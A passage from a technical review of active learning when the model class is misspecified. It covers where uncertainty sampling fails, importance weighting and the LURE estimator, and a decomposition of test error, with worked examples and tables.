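The early gain probably arises because the active learner labels the ends of the input range first, whereas a few random inputs may lie close together and leave the slope of the line almost undetermined. Averaging out label noise hardly explains the gain, because the break-even label count calculated earlier for a parabola is below one for a typical quadratic coefficient in this experiment.

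With the linear class, the learner again chooses inputs at the ends of the interval. It can label each input only once, so it works through the pool from the ends inwards. The table gives the calculated error on the whole interval, averaged over the random cubics and ignoring label noise and the influence of the prior.

| Labels | Share of the pool | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 10.1 |
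| 50 | 25% | 6.7 |
| 100 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 150 | 75% | 3.1 |
| 200 | 100% | 2.9 |

The best line has an error of 2.9. A line fitted to 50 random inputs would already be close to this, at about 3.0.

Once the learners have labelled the whole pool, active and random sampling have used the same 200 inputs, so they must perform equally well. The experiment therefore can't show the permanent error of an active learner that can return to the same inputs indefinitely. But few real projects label their whole pool. The town with 200 valuations for 20,000 houses would label only 1% of them, and at that point the gap between active and random sampling is still close to its maximum.

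### Flexible models and real data

Rahmati and colleagues repeated the test with Gaussian process regression, which predicts an output from the labels of similar inputs. Its kernel function defines similarity and so determines which functions the model can learn easily. With a linear kernel, this is equivalent to Bayesian linear regression, and active sampling again did much worse than random sampling on the cubics. Active sampling did better with a Matérn kernel, which allows curves of almost any shape.

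Rahmati and colleagues found the same contrast on 600 records of the compressive strength of concrete. Active sampling did worse than random sampling with a linear kernel, but better with a flexible one. On a second dataset, Facebook Metrics, active sampling beat random sampling with a linear kernel. They attribute this to the task being simple, but report neither a separate measure of how well a linear function fits the data nor results for a flexible kernel. The concrete data are therefore the stronger evidence, although they come from only one dataset.

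Uncertainty sampling does better in larger benchmarks. Lu, Li and Lin (2023), in *Re-Benchmarking Pool-Based Active Learning for Binary Classification*, compared 17 active methods using a support vector machine of a kind that can draw curved boundaries. Uncertainty sampling was competitive on most datasets, while more than half of the methods had no significant advantage over random sampling. The gains were often small. Accuracy, averaged over the whole run, rose from 74.6% to 77.6% on the Sonar dataset, but only from 87.18% to 87.20% on Tic. The later version of the study, *An Expanded Benchmark That Rediscovers and Affirms the Edge of Uncertainty Sampling* (2025), again supports uncertainty sampling for tabular data.

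Lu and colleagues also found that uncertainty sampling worked less well when one model chose the inputs and another learned from them. In one setup, logistic regression, which draws straight boundaries, chose which inputs to label for a support vector machine. A more flexible final model therefore doesn't fully make up for choosing the data with a simpler one.

Whether uncertainty sampling helps can also depend on the metric. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) tested it on three tabular datasets with clean labels and found that it improved balanced accuracy, averaged over the run, by 1.09 to 1.77 percentage points. But on one of the three, it reduced average precision and lowered the true-positive rate at fixed false-positive rates.

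Uncertainty sampling can also fail with flexible models. In *When Active Learning Fails*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on materials without fluorine, then used active learning to add data on compounds that contained it. When the models predicted formation energy, random sampling did at least as well as choosing the most uncertain compounds until about a fifth of the pool had been used. When they predicted band gap, an electronic property, no uncertainty estimate beat random sampling. Calibration, which adjusts the stated uncertainties to match errors on familiar data, didn't solve the problem, partly because simple rescaling leaves the ranking of the compounds almost unchanged. Neural networks and two kinds of tree-based model showed similar patterns, so Dale and colleagues conclude that limited model capacity can't be the only cause.

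Uncertainty sampling can also fail because the acquisition function doesn't match the target distribution. In *Active Learning for Gaussian Process Regression Under Self-Induced Boltzmann Weights* (2026), uncertainty sampling sometimes did worse than random sampling because it queried uncertain regions that had little weight in the target distribution. Attributing a failure to misspecification therefore requires an experiment that varies the model class while keeping the data fixed, as the cubic and concrete tests did.

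### Estimating the error directly

If the variance is a poor guide to the error, a learner could try to estimate the error itself. Rahmati and colleagues propose two ways to do this. The first is to train a second, more flexible model $g$ on the same labels and to query wherever

$$\big(g(x)-f(x)\big)^2$$

is largest, where $f$ is the simple model. They used a Gaussian process as the second model and tested the method with a linear learner on a quadratic function with a cosine wave added. It did better than random sampling, but this was only one target function.

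The method assumes that $g$ is close to the truth where $f$ is not. If so, one might as well predict with $g$, unless the experiment requires a small model with interpretable parameters. The second model also needs informative data. If all the labels are at 0 and 1, where $f$ fits them, $g$ could predict an error at the midpoint only if its prior favors curvature.

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, train the second model on the errors themselves. These can't be errors on the training data, which would make the model look too accurate. Each new label therefore first tests the current model and only then joins its training set:

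1. Choose an input and obtain its label.
2. Record the error that the current model makes on it.
3. Add the label to the training data and refit the model.
4. Train the error predictor on all the errors recorded so far.

The recorded errors go out of date as the main model improves, so the error predictor also receives features such as the density of training data near each input and the main model's variance there. The predicted error includes label noise, so the method has to subtract an estimate of that noise. Otherwise, the learner may select inputs that are merely noisy. Repeated labels at the same input can provide the estimate, but they use up part of the budget. If noise is about the same everywhere, it doesn't affect the ranking of inputs, and the subtraction is unnecessary.

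Rahmati and colleagues' second proposal is to query where an upper bound on the error is largest. The bound comes from *Error bounds for any regression model using Gaussian processes with gradient information* (Savvides, Luu and Puolamäki, 2024). It is the sum of the label noise, the remaining uncertainty about the truth and the model's squared bias. The uncertainty grows with distance from the nearest label, up to a ceiling. The bias term depends on how far the model's predictions are from the observed labels, so the bound can respond to a visible misfit, unlike the variance of a linear model.

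This bound works for any regression model, but the user must supply the noise variance and upper limits on how much and how steeply the true function varies. The bound also assumes that the function is equally variable everywhere, which is wrong if it is flat in one region and jagged in another. Savvides and colleagues suggest estimating the limits from data when the user doesn't know them. An unrepresentative sample can distort these estimates too. For example, the labels at 0 and 1 give a slope of 1, but the parabola's slope reaches 2.

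The bound can be very loose, but an active learner uses it only to rank the inputs, so a bound that is ten times too high everywhere still picks the right input. This method also did better than random sampling in the same test with the cosine wave.

Querying where the error is largest would not lead to the best model even if the learner knew the error perfectly. Suppose a learner fits a line to the parabola on the interval from 0 to 1, knows its exact error at every input, and always queries where the error is largest. It ends up with a quarter of its labels at each end and half in the middle, and its line approaches $x-\frac18$, which has the smallest possible maximum error. The average squared error of this line is about 31% above that of the best line, $x-\frac16$, whereas the variance-seeking learner's is six times that of the best line. The rule does much better than variance-seeking,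 but it still ignores how common each input is.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested this idea on images that several people had labelled. They treated the spread of human answers as the truth, which let them calculate how much worse a network's prediction was than the best possible one for each image. They then requested labels for the images with the largest excess error. On seven image-classification datasets, the results ranged from 7.4% worse than random sampling to 1.4% better. For predicting the apparent age of faces, the method reduced the error by 2.8% or 7.5% relative to random sampling, depending on the kind of training labels. Selecting images by standard uncertainty scores generally worked better than selecting them by the true excess error.

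A large error at one input may reveal little about other inputs. When choosing a single input to label next, the best score is the expected reduction in error over the whole target distribution. Calculating this score requires retraining the model for every candidate input and every possible label, so in practice learners have to approximate it. If they use their own model to predict the labels, misspecification again affects which input they choose.

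### A boundary that does not exist

In classification, uncertainty sampling usually requests labels for points near the decision boundary, where the predicted class probabilities are most nearly equal. *Shift-Pessimistic Active Learning Using Robust Bias-Aware Prediction* (Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart, 2015) gives an example in which the learner uses its labels on a boundary that does not exist.

The learner uses logistic regression to separate pluses from stars in a plane. Its first label is a plus. Its second, for the point farthest to the bottom left, is a star because of noise. The learner fits a boundary between the two points and extends it across the whole plane. The model is least certain near this boundary, so the learner requests more labels there to locate it more exactly. After ten labels, the model still makes confident and badly wrong predictions elsewhere, where the learner hasn't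 requested a label that could correct them.

Logistic regression would fit the complete dataset fairly well, so Liu and colleagues blame the failure mainly on the learner's confidence about points far from its labeled data, rather than on the lack of a suitable model in the class. As in the gamble experiment, earlier labels influence which points are labeled later, so one misleading label can have lasting effects.

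Their alternative assumes the worst about the labels it has not seen. They set up a game in which the learner chooses probabilities to minimize its loss over all the data, while an adversary chooses the true probabilities to maximize that loss. The adversary must keep certain averages, such as the mean of each feature within each class, consistent with the labelled sample. For two classes, the solution is a logistic model with a modified score:

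$$P(\text{plus}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(x)/w(x)}}.$$

Here $s(x)$ is an ordinary logistic score and $w(x)$ is the density ratio. A score of 3 normally gives a probability of 95%. In a region that the sample underrepresents tenfold, $w$ is 10, so the score falls to 0.3 and the probability to 57%. The learner is therefore uncertain wherever it has few labels, and uncertainty sampling selects points there.

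Liu and colleagues prove that the average uncertainty of this predictor is at least as large as its actual loss, provided that the true label probabilities satisfy the constraints on the adversary. A high loss therefore comes with high average uncertainty, which predictive variance does not guarantee. The true label probabilities do not have to belong to the logistic family, but the method needs good density estimates. If the estimated sampling density is too narrow, the predictor remains uncertain almost everywhere. If it is too broad, the predictor extrapolates too confidently and the guarantee may fail.

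Liu and colleagues tested the method on four small datasets, with 20 labels per run and 30 random splits of the data. With ordinary logistic regression, active sampling had a higher loss than random sampling throughout the run on Iris and Seed, and for the first ten labels on Banknote. The pessimistic active learner did about as well as the other methods or better on all four datasets. On the fourth, E. coli, ordinary active learning did not have the same early disadvantage, because patterns in the first few labels held for the rest of the data. When both methods used random samples on E. coli, ordinary logistic regression had overtaken the pessimistic predictor by the twentieth label.

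## Reweighting the sample in linear regression and in neural networks

An active learner that has collected too many labels from one part of the target distribution can count each of them for less when it fits its model. Importance weighting multiplies the loss at each labelled input by the density ratio $w(x)=p(x)/q(x)$, so a least-squares learner minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2.$$

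With unlimited data, this average becomes

$$\int\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,E\big[(Y-f(x))^2\mid x\big]\,q(x)\,dx=E_p\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big].$$

The sampling density cancels, leaving the error on the target distribution. The function in the class that minimizes this error is the best-in-class predictor, whether or not the class contains the true function. The cancellation requires $q(x)$ to be positive wherever $p(x)$ is, because weighting cannot make up for labels the learner never requests.

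In the earlier example of the town, the smallest and largest houses made up a tenth of all houses but received half of the visits, so their density ratio was 0.2 and that of the other houses was 1.8. If 200 valuations are weighted by these ratios, the 100 from the extremes count as 20 and the other 100 as 180, which restores the town's proportions of one to nine.

The correction reduces precision. If all labels are equally noisy, a weighted average of them is as precise as an unweighted average of $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$ labels. Here that number is about 122, although the town pays for 200 valuations.

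### Mixing random and actively chosen labels

The line fitted to the parabola $x^2$ shows what this cost can amount to. A learner that puts all its labels at 0 and 1 has nothing to reweight, so let it send a share $s$ of its labels to random inputs between 0 and 1 and split the rest equally between the endpoints. (Here $s$ is a share, not the spread of the inputs.)

Without weights, the labelled inputs have a variance of $(3-2s)/12$, compared with $1/12$ for the target. By the earlier error formula for symmetric designs, the expected error is then about

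$$\frac1{180}+\frac{(1-s)^2}{36}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{4-2s}{3-2s}.$$

The amplification, $(1-s)^2/36$, is proportional to the square of the active share, $1-s$. Choosing half of the points to label at random therefore removes three quarters of the amplification, even though the learner does not correct for the sampling bias.

Importance weights remove the rest. Under a uniform target, the two endpoints have no probability at all, so their density ratio is 0, while every random input has a ratio of $1/s$. The weighted fit therefore ignores the endpoint labels and uses only the $sn$ random ones. Its error is about

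$$\frac1{180}+\frac{2\sigma^2}{sn}.$$

As $s$ approaches 0, the variance grows without limit. At $s=0$, every weight is zero, so the learner has no data to fit. The table compares the options for $\sigma=1$.

| Labels | Half random, unweighted | Half random, weighted | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.026 |
| 360 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Unlimited | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

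Weighting the mixed sample helps only after 360 labels. Even then it does worse than labeling randomly chosen points from the start, because the weights discard half of the labels. If a learner will weight its labels, its sampling distribution needs to overlap with the target distribution.

### Choosing inputs for a weighted fit

In *Active Learning for Misspecified Models* (2005), Sugiyama chose the sampling distribution on the assumption that the fit would be weighted. He first worked out when the weights are unnecessary. Let $\delta$ be the typical size of the misfit between the truth and the best-in-class predictor. In an unweighted fit, the misfit adds an error of order $\delta^2$, which does not depend on the number of labels $n$, while label noise adds an error of order $1/n$. A learner can therefore ignore misspecification if $\delta$ is small compared with $1/\sqrt n$.

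In a weighted fit, the misfit adds only about $\delta^2/n$ to the unavoidable error. When the misfit is small, only the variance matters, so Sugiyama proposed choosing the sampling density that minimizes the variance of the weighted fit. The learner can calculate this variance, up to the noise level, before requesting any labels.

He tested the method by fitting a quadratic to the function $1-x+x^2+\delta x^3$, where $\delta$ is now the cubic coefficient. The target distribution was normal with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.4, and each learner received 100 labels with a noise standard deviation of 0.3. The active learners could choose among normal densities with the same mean, from somewhat narrower than the target to two and a half times as wide. The table gives the errors in thousandths, excluding label noise and misspecification error.

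| Method | $\delta=0$ | $\delta=0.04$ | $\delta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, weighted | 1.99 | 2.02 | 5.94 |
| Active, unweighted | 1.34 | 3.27 | 303 |
| Random, unweighted | 2.60 | 2.62 | 6.87 |

When the model class was correct, the unweighted active learner did best, and weighting lost part of its advantage. At $\delta=0.04$ it did worst of the three, although the true curve looks almost quadratic. The variance criterion for unweighted fits favours the widest density available, and a quadratic fitted to a cubic over that range has the wrong slope in the middle. At $\delta=0.04$, this adds about 1.6 thousandths to the error at any number of labels, slightly more than the learner's whole variance at 100 labels. With 10 labels, the variance would have been roughly ten times larger, and the same misfit would hardly have mattered. At $\delta=0.5$, the wrong slope adds about 250 thousandths,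 which is most of the reported 303.

Sugiyama also ran the three methods on eight benchmark datasets, with 1,000 labels each and a model with 50 terms. The weighted active learner beat random sampling on all eight. The unweighted active learner beat the weighted one on three datasets, where he suspected that the model was almost correct. On the other five, it did no better than random sampling. He did not recommend the method for badly misspecified models, where he thought choosing a better model was more important.

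These calculations require the target density, which is hard to estimate when inputs have many features. Sugiyama and Nakajima (2009), in *Pool-based active learning in approximate linear regression*, avoided this problem for a learner that picks from a pool of unlabelled target inputs. If it picks each input with probability proportional to some function $b(x)$, the density ratio is proportional to $1/b(x)$, and the learner knows $b$ because it chose it. They recommend functions of the form

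$$b_\lambda(x)=\big(\phi(x)^\top U^{-1}\phi(x)\big)^\lambda,$$

where $U$ is the average of $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$ over the pool. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives random sampling, and the learner searches for the best value, mainly around $\lambda=\frac12$.

For a line and a uniform target between 0 and 1, the bracket equals $1+12(x-\frac12)^2$. With $\lambda=\frac12$, the learner samples the ends twice as densely as the middle. This choice minimizes the large-sample variance of the weighted fit, at about $1.90\,\sigma^2/n$ compared with $2\sigma^2/n$ for random sampling. Active sampling with full importance weights can therefore save at most about 5% of the labels here. The endpoint design cuts the variance by a third but converges to the wrong line. The saving depends on the problem, and in Sugiyama's example with a correct model class, the weighted active learner had 23% less error than random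 sampling.

Bach, in *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models* (2006), extended the analysis to a family of models that includes logistic regression. He warned that using only full importance weights might not be optimal, because of their variance. After each label, his algorithm uses an estimate of the loss on the target to search for the best compromise between the current weights and the full importance weights, following Shimodaira's result for moderate samples. It also limits how much the importance weights can vary.

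In simulations with up to 100 labels, a version that chose each new input as if its label would have a weight of 1 did better than one that assumed the full importance weight. Three standard active learning methods, including uncertainty sampling, did worse than random sampling and converged to the wrong model. Bach's proofs for misspecified models assume that the learner draws its inputs independently. When inputs depend on earlier labels, his proof covers only well-specified models, where the weights aren't needed to reach the right answer.

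### Buying labels with a known probability

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2009) closed this gap for a learner that sees inputs one at a time, drawn at random from the target distribution. The learner calculates a probability $p_t$ from everything it has seen so far, requests the label with that probability, and gives the labeled input a weight of $1/p_t$. If $p_t=0.05$, for example, it requests the label one time in twenty and counts that input twenty times when it does. On average, each input therefore contributes the same as if the learner had requested every label, even though $p_t$ depends on earlier labels.

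The method stands or falls with the choice of $p_t$, because very small probabilities lead to very large weights. Beygelzimer and colleagues keep a set $H_t$ of candidate predictors whose weighted loss so far is close to the lowest, and set

$$p_t=\max_{f,g\in H_t,\;y}\big[\ell(f(x_t),y)-\ell(g(x_t),y)\big],$$

where losses lie between 0 and 1. If two remaining candidates would have losses of 0.9 and 0.2 for some possible label, the learner buys the label with a probability of at least 0.7. If all remaining candidates make the same prediction, the probability is zero.

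A probability of zero is harmless here because the missing label could not have changed the ranking of the candidates. The rule also limits the variance, because the difference in loss between any two remaining candidates is at most $p_t$, and therefore at most 1 after division by $p_t$.

For a finite class $H$, the guarantee holds for any data distribution, whether or not the class contains the truth. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the best-in-class predictor $h^*$ always stays in the candidate set, and the predictor $h_T$ that the learner returns after $T$ inputs satisfies

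$$L(h_T)-L(h^*)\le2\Delta_{T-1},\qquad\Delta_t=\sqrt{\frac8t\ln\frac{t(t+1)|H_t|^2}{\delta}},$$

where $L$ is the expected loss on the target. The extra loss goes to zero, so nothing remains of the amplification. The bound is loose, however. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and $\delta=0.05$, it allows an extra loss of up to 0.34.

The number of labels the learner requests depends on $L(h^*)$, the loss of the best predictor in the class. For many loss functions, Beygelzimer and colleagues show that the learner requests about $L(h^*)\,T+\sqrt T$ labels from $T$ examples, up to constants that depend on the problem. When the class is misspecified, $L(h^*)$ stays above zero, so the learner has to keep requesting labels for a fixed share of the examples. Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that no active learner can avoid this in the worst case. If the best classifier has an error rate of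 $\eta$, active learning can reduce the number of labels by a factor of at most about $1/\eta$, which is four when $\eta$ is 25%.

In an experiment on telling handwritten threes from fives, a linear classifier trained this way used fewer than a third of the 2,000 labels and did about as well as one trained on all of them. A version based on decision trees did as well with 65.6% of the labels as with the full set. In that version, the probability of requesting a label was always at least 0.1, so no weight exceeded 10. Neither experiment compared the method with a random sample of the same size, so the results show that it preserved accuracy but not how much it gained over random sampling.

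### Correcting for a finite pool

Most active learners choose inputs from a pool, rather than seeing them one at a time, and label each one at most once. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that ordinary importance weights fail in this setting.

Suppose the pool has $N$ inputs and the learner picks its $m$th input with probability $q_m$. The ordinary weight would be $1/(Nq_m)$. If the learner picks at random from a pool of 100 until it has labelled everything, the first input has probability 1/100 and weight 1, while the last has probability 1 and weight 1/100. The weights average 0.505, so the learner would estimate its loss at about half the true value despite having every label. The error arises because each draw represents only the inputs that are still unlabelled.

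The remedy starts by adding back the losses at the inputs that already have labels. Each draw then gives an unbiased estimate of the loss on the whole pool, but a simple average of these estimates counts early labels more than late ones. Farquhar and colleagues therefore combine them so that the expected weight is 1 at every position. They call the result the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. With a budget of $M$ labels, the weight of the $m$th is

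$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac1{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right).$$

Random sampling makes the bracket zero, so every weight is 1. The weights are also all 1 once the learner has labelled the whole pool. In the town, with 200 valuations from a pool of 20,000 houses, a house gets a weight of about 0.1 if the learner was ten times as likely to pick it as random sampling would have been, and about 10 if the learner was a tenth as likely.

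LURE is unbiased only if every unlabelled input has a positive probability of being picked next. If the learner could never pick some inputs, the estimate would omit their losses, and reweighting the other labels could not recover them. The method of Beygelzimer and colleagues can skip inputs on which all candidates agree because it only needs the differences in loss between candidates, whereas LURE estimates the loss itself. To use LURE, an algorithm that always takes the highest-scoring input must therefore add some randomness, for example by drawing inputs with probabilities that rise with the score or by picking at random some of the time.

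A small amount of random sampling satisfies the theorem but may not help much. Suppose the town's algorithm visits the highest-scoring house 90% of the time and a random house otherwise. The highest-scoring houses get weights of at most about 0.01, and the random ones get weights of nearly 10. The fit then depends almost entirely on the 20 or so valuations, out of 200, that were chosen at random, much as the weighted line depended on its randomly chosen points.

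The weights can reduce variance as well as bias, though, if the sampling probabilities are well chosen. If the learner could sample inputs in proportion to their loss, the LURE estimate would equal the loss on the whole pool after any number of labels. The losses are not known in advance, but a good acquisition function can approximate them.

### A line and a Bayesian neural network

Farquhar and colleagues first checked that the weights remove the bias from the estimated loss of a fixed model. They define active learning bias as the gap between the true loss and the average unweighted estimate from an active sample. In a separate test, they then trained models with the weights.

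The first model was a straight line fitted to a curved, wavy function. The pool held 101 inputs, 5 of them in a small cluster far from the rest, and the learner favoured inputs far from those it had already chosen. It therefore labelled too many from the small cluster, and the unweighted line tilted towards them. Over 1,000 repetitions, the weighted line had a lower loss on the target and came close to the best line after a few labels. The weights increased the variance of the loss estimates in this experiment, so the better fit came from removing bias.

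The second was a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of a single value for each. It had roughly 80,000 parameters and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. To make the task more like real applications, the researchers gave a tenth of the training images random labels and kept a hundred times as many zeros as nines. The learner sampled images with probabilities that rose steeply with their BALD score, the information each label was expected to give about the parameters. After every three new labels, the researchers trained separate networks on the same images, weighted and unweighted, so differences in the images could not explain the results.

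For a fixed network, LURE removed the bias of the estimated loss and even lowered its variance. But networks trained with its weights had a slightly higher test loss and slightly lower accuracy than those trained without them. The results were similar, or showed no clear difference, on a balanced version of the digits, on images of clothing, with another approximation to Bayesian inference, and with a small network of 50 hidden units. It also made no difference whether the network that selected the images had been trained with weights.

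### Do two biases cancel?

Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to a second bias. A flexible model fits its training data better than new data, so its training loss is too low. Active learning selects unusual and difficult inputs, which makes the loss on an active sample too high. When the two biases are of similar size, they partly cancel, so removing only the bias from active learning leaves the training loss further from the true loss.

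The measurements fit this account. In linear regression, the bias from overfitting was small compared with the bias from active learning, so reweighting helped. For the neural network trained on images of digits, the two biases were similar in size and opposite in sign. On images of clothing, the bias from overfitting was much larger, and removing the bias from active learning changed little. The paper describes active learning with a neural network as a kind of improvised regularization.

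However, the cancellation concerns the level of the loss, while training depends on how the loss differs between parameter values. If active sampling raised the loss of every possible network by the same amount, it would offset the effect of overfitting on the loss estimate but would not change which network training selects. The explanation also requires difficult examples to lead training towards networks that generalize better, which is plausible but not shown by the measured biases.

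Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested the explanation in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, using networks that average over different depths and favour shallow, simple functions when data are scarce. These networks overfitted much less than one type that Farquhar and colleagues had used, so the weights should have helped if the explanation was right. On nine regression datasets, with 40 repetitions each, LURE again removed the bias from the loss estimates, but training with it left test performance essentially unchanged.

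Murray and colleagues argue that the two biases cannot cancel as described, because overfitting is a form of variance, and variance always adds to the error. They suggest that the weights reduce bias but add about as much variance, the same trade-off as in weighted linear regression, although they did not measure bias and variance separately. The paper is also inconsistent about whether overfitting or active learning caused the larger bias in these networks, which makes the experiment a weaker test. Farquhar's 2022 thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, kept the cancellation explanation.

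### Is a flexible network well-specified?

A simpler possible explanation is that a large network is so close to well-specified that reweighting the sample only adds variance. A network with 80,000 parameters can represent the relation between images and digits far better than a line can represent a parabola.

But that argument applies in the limit of unlimited data. Ge and colleagues' guarantee for well-specified classes also requires enough labels to determine the parameters, and a few dozen labels do not determine 80,000 of them. Many networks then fit the labels, and which one training produces depends on the prior, the starting point and when training stops. Any of these can make the trained network behave like a misspecified model even if its class contains the truth, as regularization did in the ensembles of Jiménez and colleagues.

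Reweighting does little to correct this kind of error. Suppose a learner has noiseless labels of $x^2$ at 0, 1/2 and 1. A line cannot pass through all three points, so the weights determine how far it misses each one. A quadratic passes through all three under any positive weights. Many polynomials of degree ten do too, and they all have a weighted loss of zero, so changing the weights doesn't favor any of them. The learner's predictions between the labeled points depend on how it chooses among these polynomials.

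Research on importance weighting outside active learning has produced similar results. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reviews findings that weights affect large models less than small ones. It also reports that when a model can separate the classes perfectly, weighting common losses may change the speed of training but not the final model. In a small study, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), weights influenced networks early in training but then lost most of their effect. The study's test of covariate shift was inconclusive. Weights could still affect the Bayesian network on digits because its prior and early stopping kept it from fitting every label.

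Farquhar and colleagues add that in a linear model each label affects the whole function, whereas in a deep network it mostly affects predictions for similar inputs. Too many labels from one region therefore distort a linear fit everywhere, but may do a network little harm outside that region. The network's main problem is then the regions with no labels, and reweighting the existing labels does not supply the missing ones.

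### Tests since 2021

The main later test agrees with the 2021 result. In *Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning*, Kalkanli, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025) trained networks on MNIST, using the entropy of the predictions to choose which images to label. LURE weights lowered accuracy relative to ordinary training. One of the four selection rules always took the highest-scoring images, which violates LURE's condition on selection probabilities, but the other three drew images at random according to their scores.

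Kalkanli and colleagues propose a different correction, adding the probability of the learner's own selections to the training objective. Across several datasets, this raised accuracy after 100 labels by an average of 6% when the learner requested labels one at a time, and by 10.5% when it requested them in batches of ten. When the learner draws inputs according to their entropy, the simplified term used in the experiments rewards the network for staying uncertain about the selected inputs. The gain may therefore come from regularization rather than from correcting the sample, which would fit the view that overconfidence harms networks trained on few labels more than convergence to the wrong limit does.

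No one appears to have published a comparison of large pretrained models trained on actively chosen labels with and without LURE weights. Researchers have instead used LURE to evaluate language models. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) and *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) both use it to estimate the loss of a model that has finished training. Such a model cannot overfit to the selected labels, so the only question is whether the selection reduces variance.

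Another kind of weighting does help when fine-tuning language models. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) selects training examples and then weights them so that their combined gradient, the direction in which they move the parameters, matches that of the target task. Adding the weights improved results in most of the settings tested, and training on 5% of the data could beat training on all of it. These weights do not correct for the probability of selection, so the result shows that weighting can matter in a large model but provides little evidence about active learning bias.

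Whether a pretrained model needs importance weights may depend on how much of it the learner trains. A common shortcut is to freeze the network and refit only its last layer, which is a linear model on fixed features. *Thumb on the Scale* studies this kind of retraining when there are more examples than parameters, so the model cannot fit every label and the weights affect the solution. An active learner that trained only the last layer would have much the same problem as the line fitted to the parabola, unless the true relationship happened to be linear in the features.

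The features could also reduce the drawbacks of weighting. When two inputs have very different density ratios but the same representation in the network, a learner can give both their average weight. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, weights based on a representation give a lower expected loss on the target than weights based on the original inputs, even for a misspecified class. The representation must preserve the information that matters for the label, and the sample must be large enough.

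## Designs for a wrong model: locating sound sources and timing blood samples

Reweighting is meant to correct a sample after it has been collected. When the model class may be wrong, a learner can instead allow for this when choosing its inputs. Tang and colleagues built an acquisition function to do this and tested it in simulations of locating sound sources and timing blood samples. It had the lowest error in both, although its samples were the least representative of the target distribution. The method is based on an analysis of test error from an earlier version of the paper, *Generalization Analysis for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025).

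### Three parts of the test error

Let $f_p$ again be the best-in-class predictor and $\hat f$ the function the learner fits. At every input, the learner's error is the sum of two others:

$$\hat f-\mu=(f_p-\mu)+(\hat f-f_p).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the target distribution gives

$$E_p[(\hat f-\mu)^2]=E_p[(f_p-\mu)^2]+E_p[(\hat f-f_p)^2]+2E_p[(f_p-\mu)(\hat f-f_p)].$$

The first part is the misspecification error, and the second is the estimation error. The third is the interaction between them, which Tang and colleagues call error (de-)amplification. It is positive when the two errors tend to have the same sign, for example when the best-in-class predictor is too high and the learner's predictor is higher still. It is negative when they tend to have opposite signs.

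For a least-squares line, the interaction is zero. If the truth is $x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1 and the labels are at the two ends, the learner fits $y=x$. The best line is $x-\frac16$, so the two lines differ by $\frac16$ everywhere. The error of the best line, $x-\frac16-x^2$, averages zero over the interval. The interaction is therefore $2\cdot\frac16\cdot0=0$, and the test error is $\frac1{180}+\frac1{36}=\frac1{30}$, as before.

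The same is true of any line fitted to any sample. The difference between two lines is itself a line. If the error of the best line were correlated with that difference, adding a small multiple of the difference to the best line, or subtracting one from it, would give a line with less error, so the original line could not have been the best.

This argument can fail for nonlinear models, because adding a multiple of $\hat f-f_p$ to $f_p$ may give a function outside the class. For instance, the average of two drug-concentration curves with different absorption rates is generally not the curve for any single rate. The learner then can't move from $f_p$ in that direction, so the correlation need not be zero.

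The earlier class of two predictors illustrates the interaction. On the target strip, the truth was 0.5, the flat predictor gave 0.6 and the stepped one gave 0.9. A learner that picks the stepped predictor has a test error of $0.01+0.09+0.06=0.16$, where the last term is the interaction. If the stepped predictor gave 0.1 instead, it would be equally far from the truth on the other side, and the error would be $0.01+0.25-0.10=0.16$. The interaction would be 0.16 lower, but the estimation error would be 0.16 higher, so the learner would be no better off.

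No member of the class has a lower test error than $f_p$, so a negative interaction can at most cancel the estimation error and can't reduce the misspecification error. If the class contains every average of two of its members, the interaction is never negative.

### The interaction on the training data

The learner knows neither $\mu$ nor $f_p$, so it can't calculate the interaction. To connect the test error with the choice of inputs, Tang and colleagues use the average of the same product over the sampling distribution:

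$$\hat A=E_q[(\hat f-f_p)(f_p-\mu)].$$

Suppose that $f_p$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth everywhere, and that all labels and predictions lie between −1 and 1. For least squares over a finite class, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the test error is at most

$$C\left(\varepsilon^2+\frac{224\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{3n}-2\hat A\right)\quad\text{if }\hat A<0,$$

$$C\left(\varepsilon^2+\frac{128\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{3n}-\sqrt3\,\hat A\right)\quad\text{if }\hat A\ge0.$$

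This adds the interaction to the $C\varepsilon^2$ bound of Amortila and colleagues, but a positive $\hat A$ lowers the bound, whereas a positive interaction on the target raises the test error.

The sign changes because the learner selects an $\hat f$ that fits the labels at least as well as $f_p$ does. If the two errors add up on the training inputs, $\hat f$ fits the labels worse than $f_p$, and a learner with enough labels will reject it unless $\hat f$ and $f_p$ are nearly identical. But $\hat f$ can be far from $f_p$ and still fit the labels well if the errors offset each other on those inputs.

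The original stepped predictor is an example. It differs from the flat one by 0.3 on the strip and by −0.1 elsewhere, while the flat predictor is 0.1 too high throughout. With a sixteenth of the training inputs on the strip,

$$\hat A=\tfrac1{16}(0.03)-\tfrac{15}{16}(0.01)=-0.0075.$$

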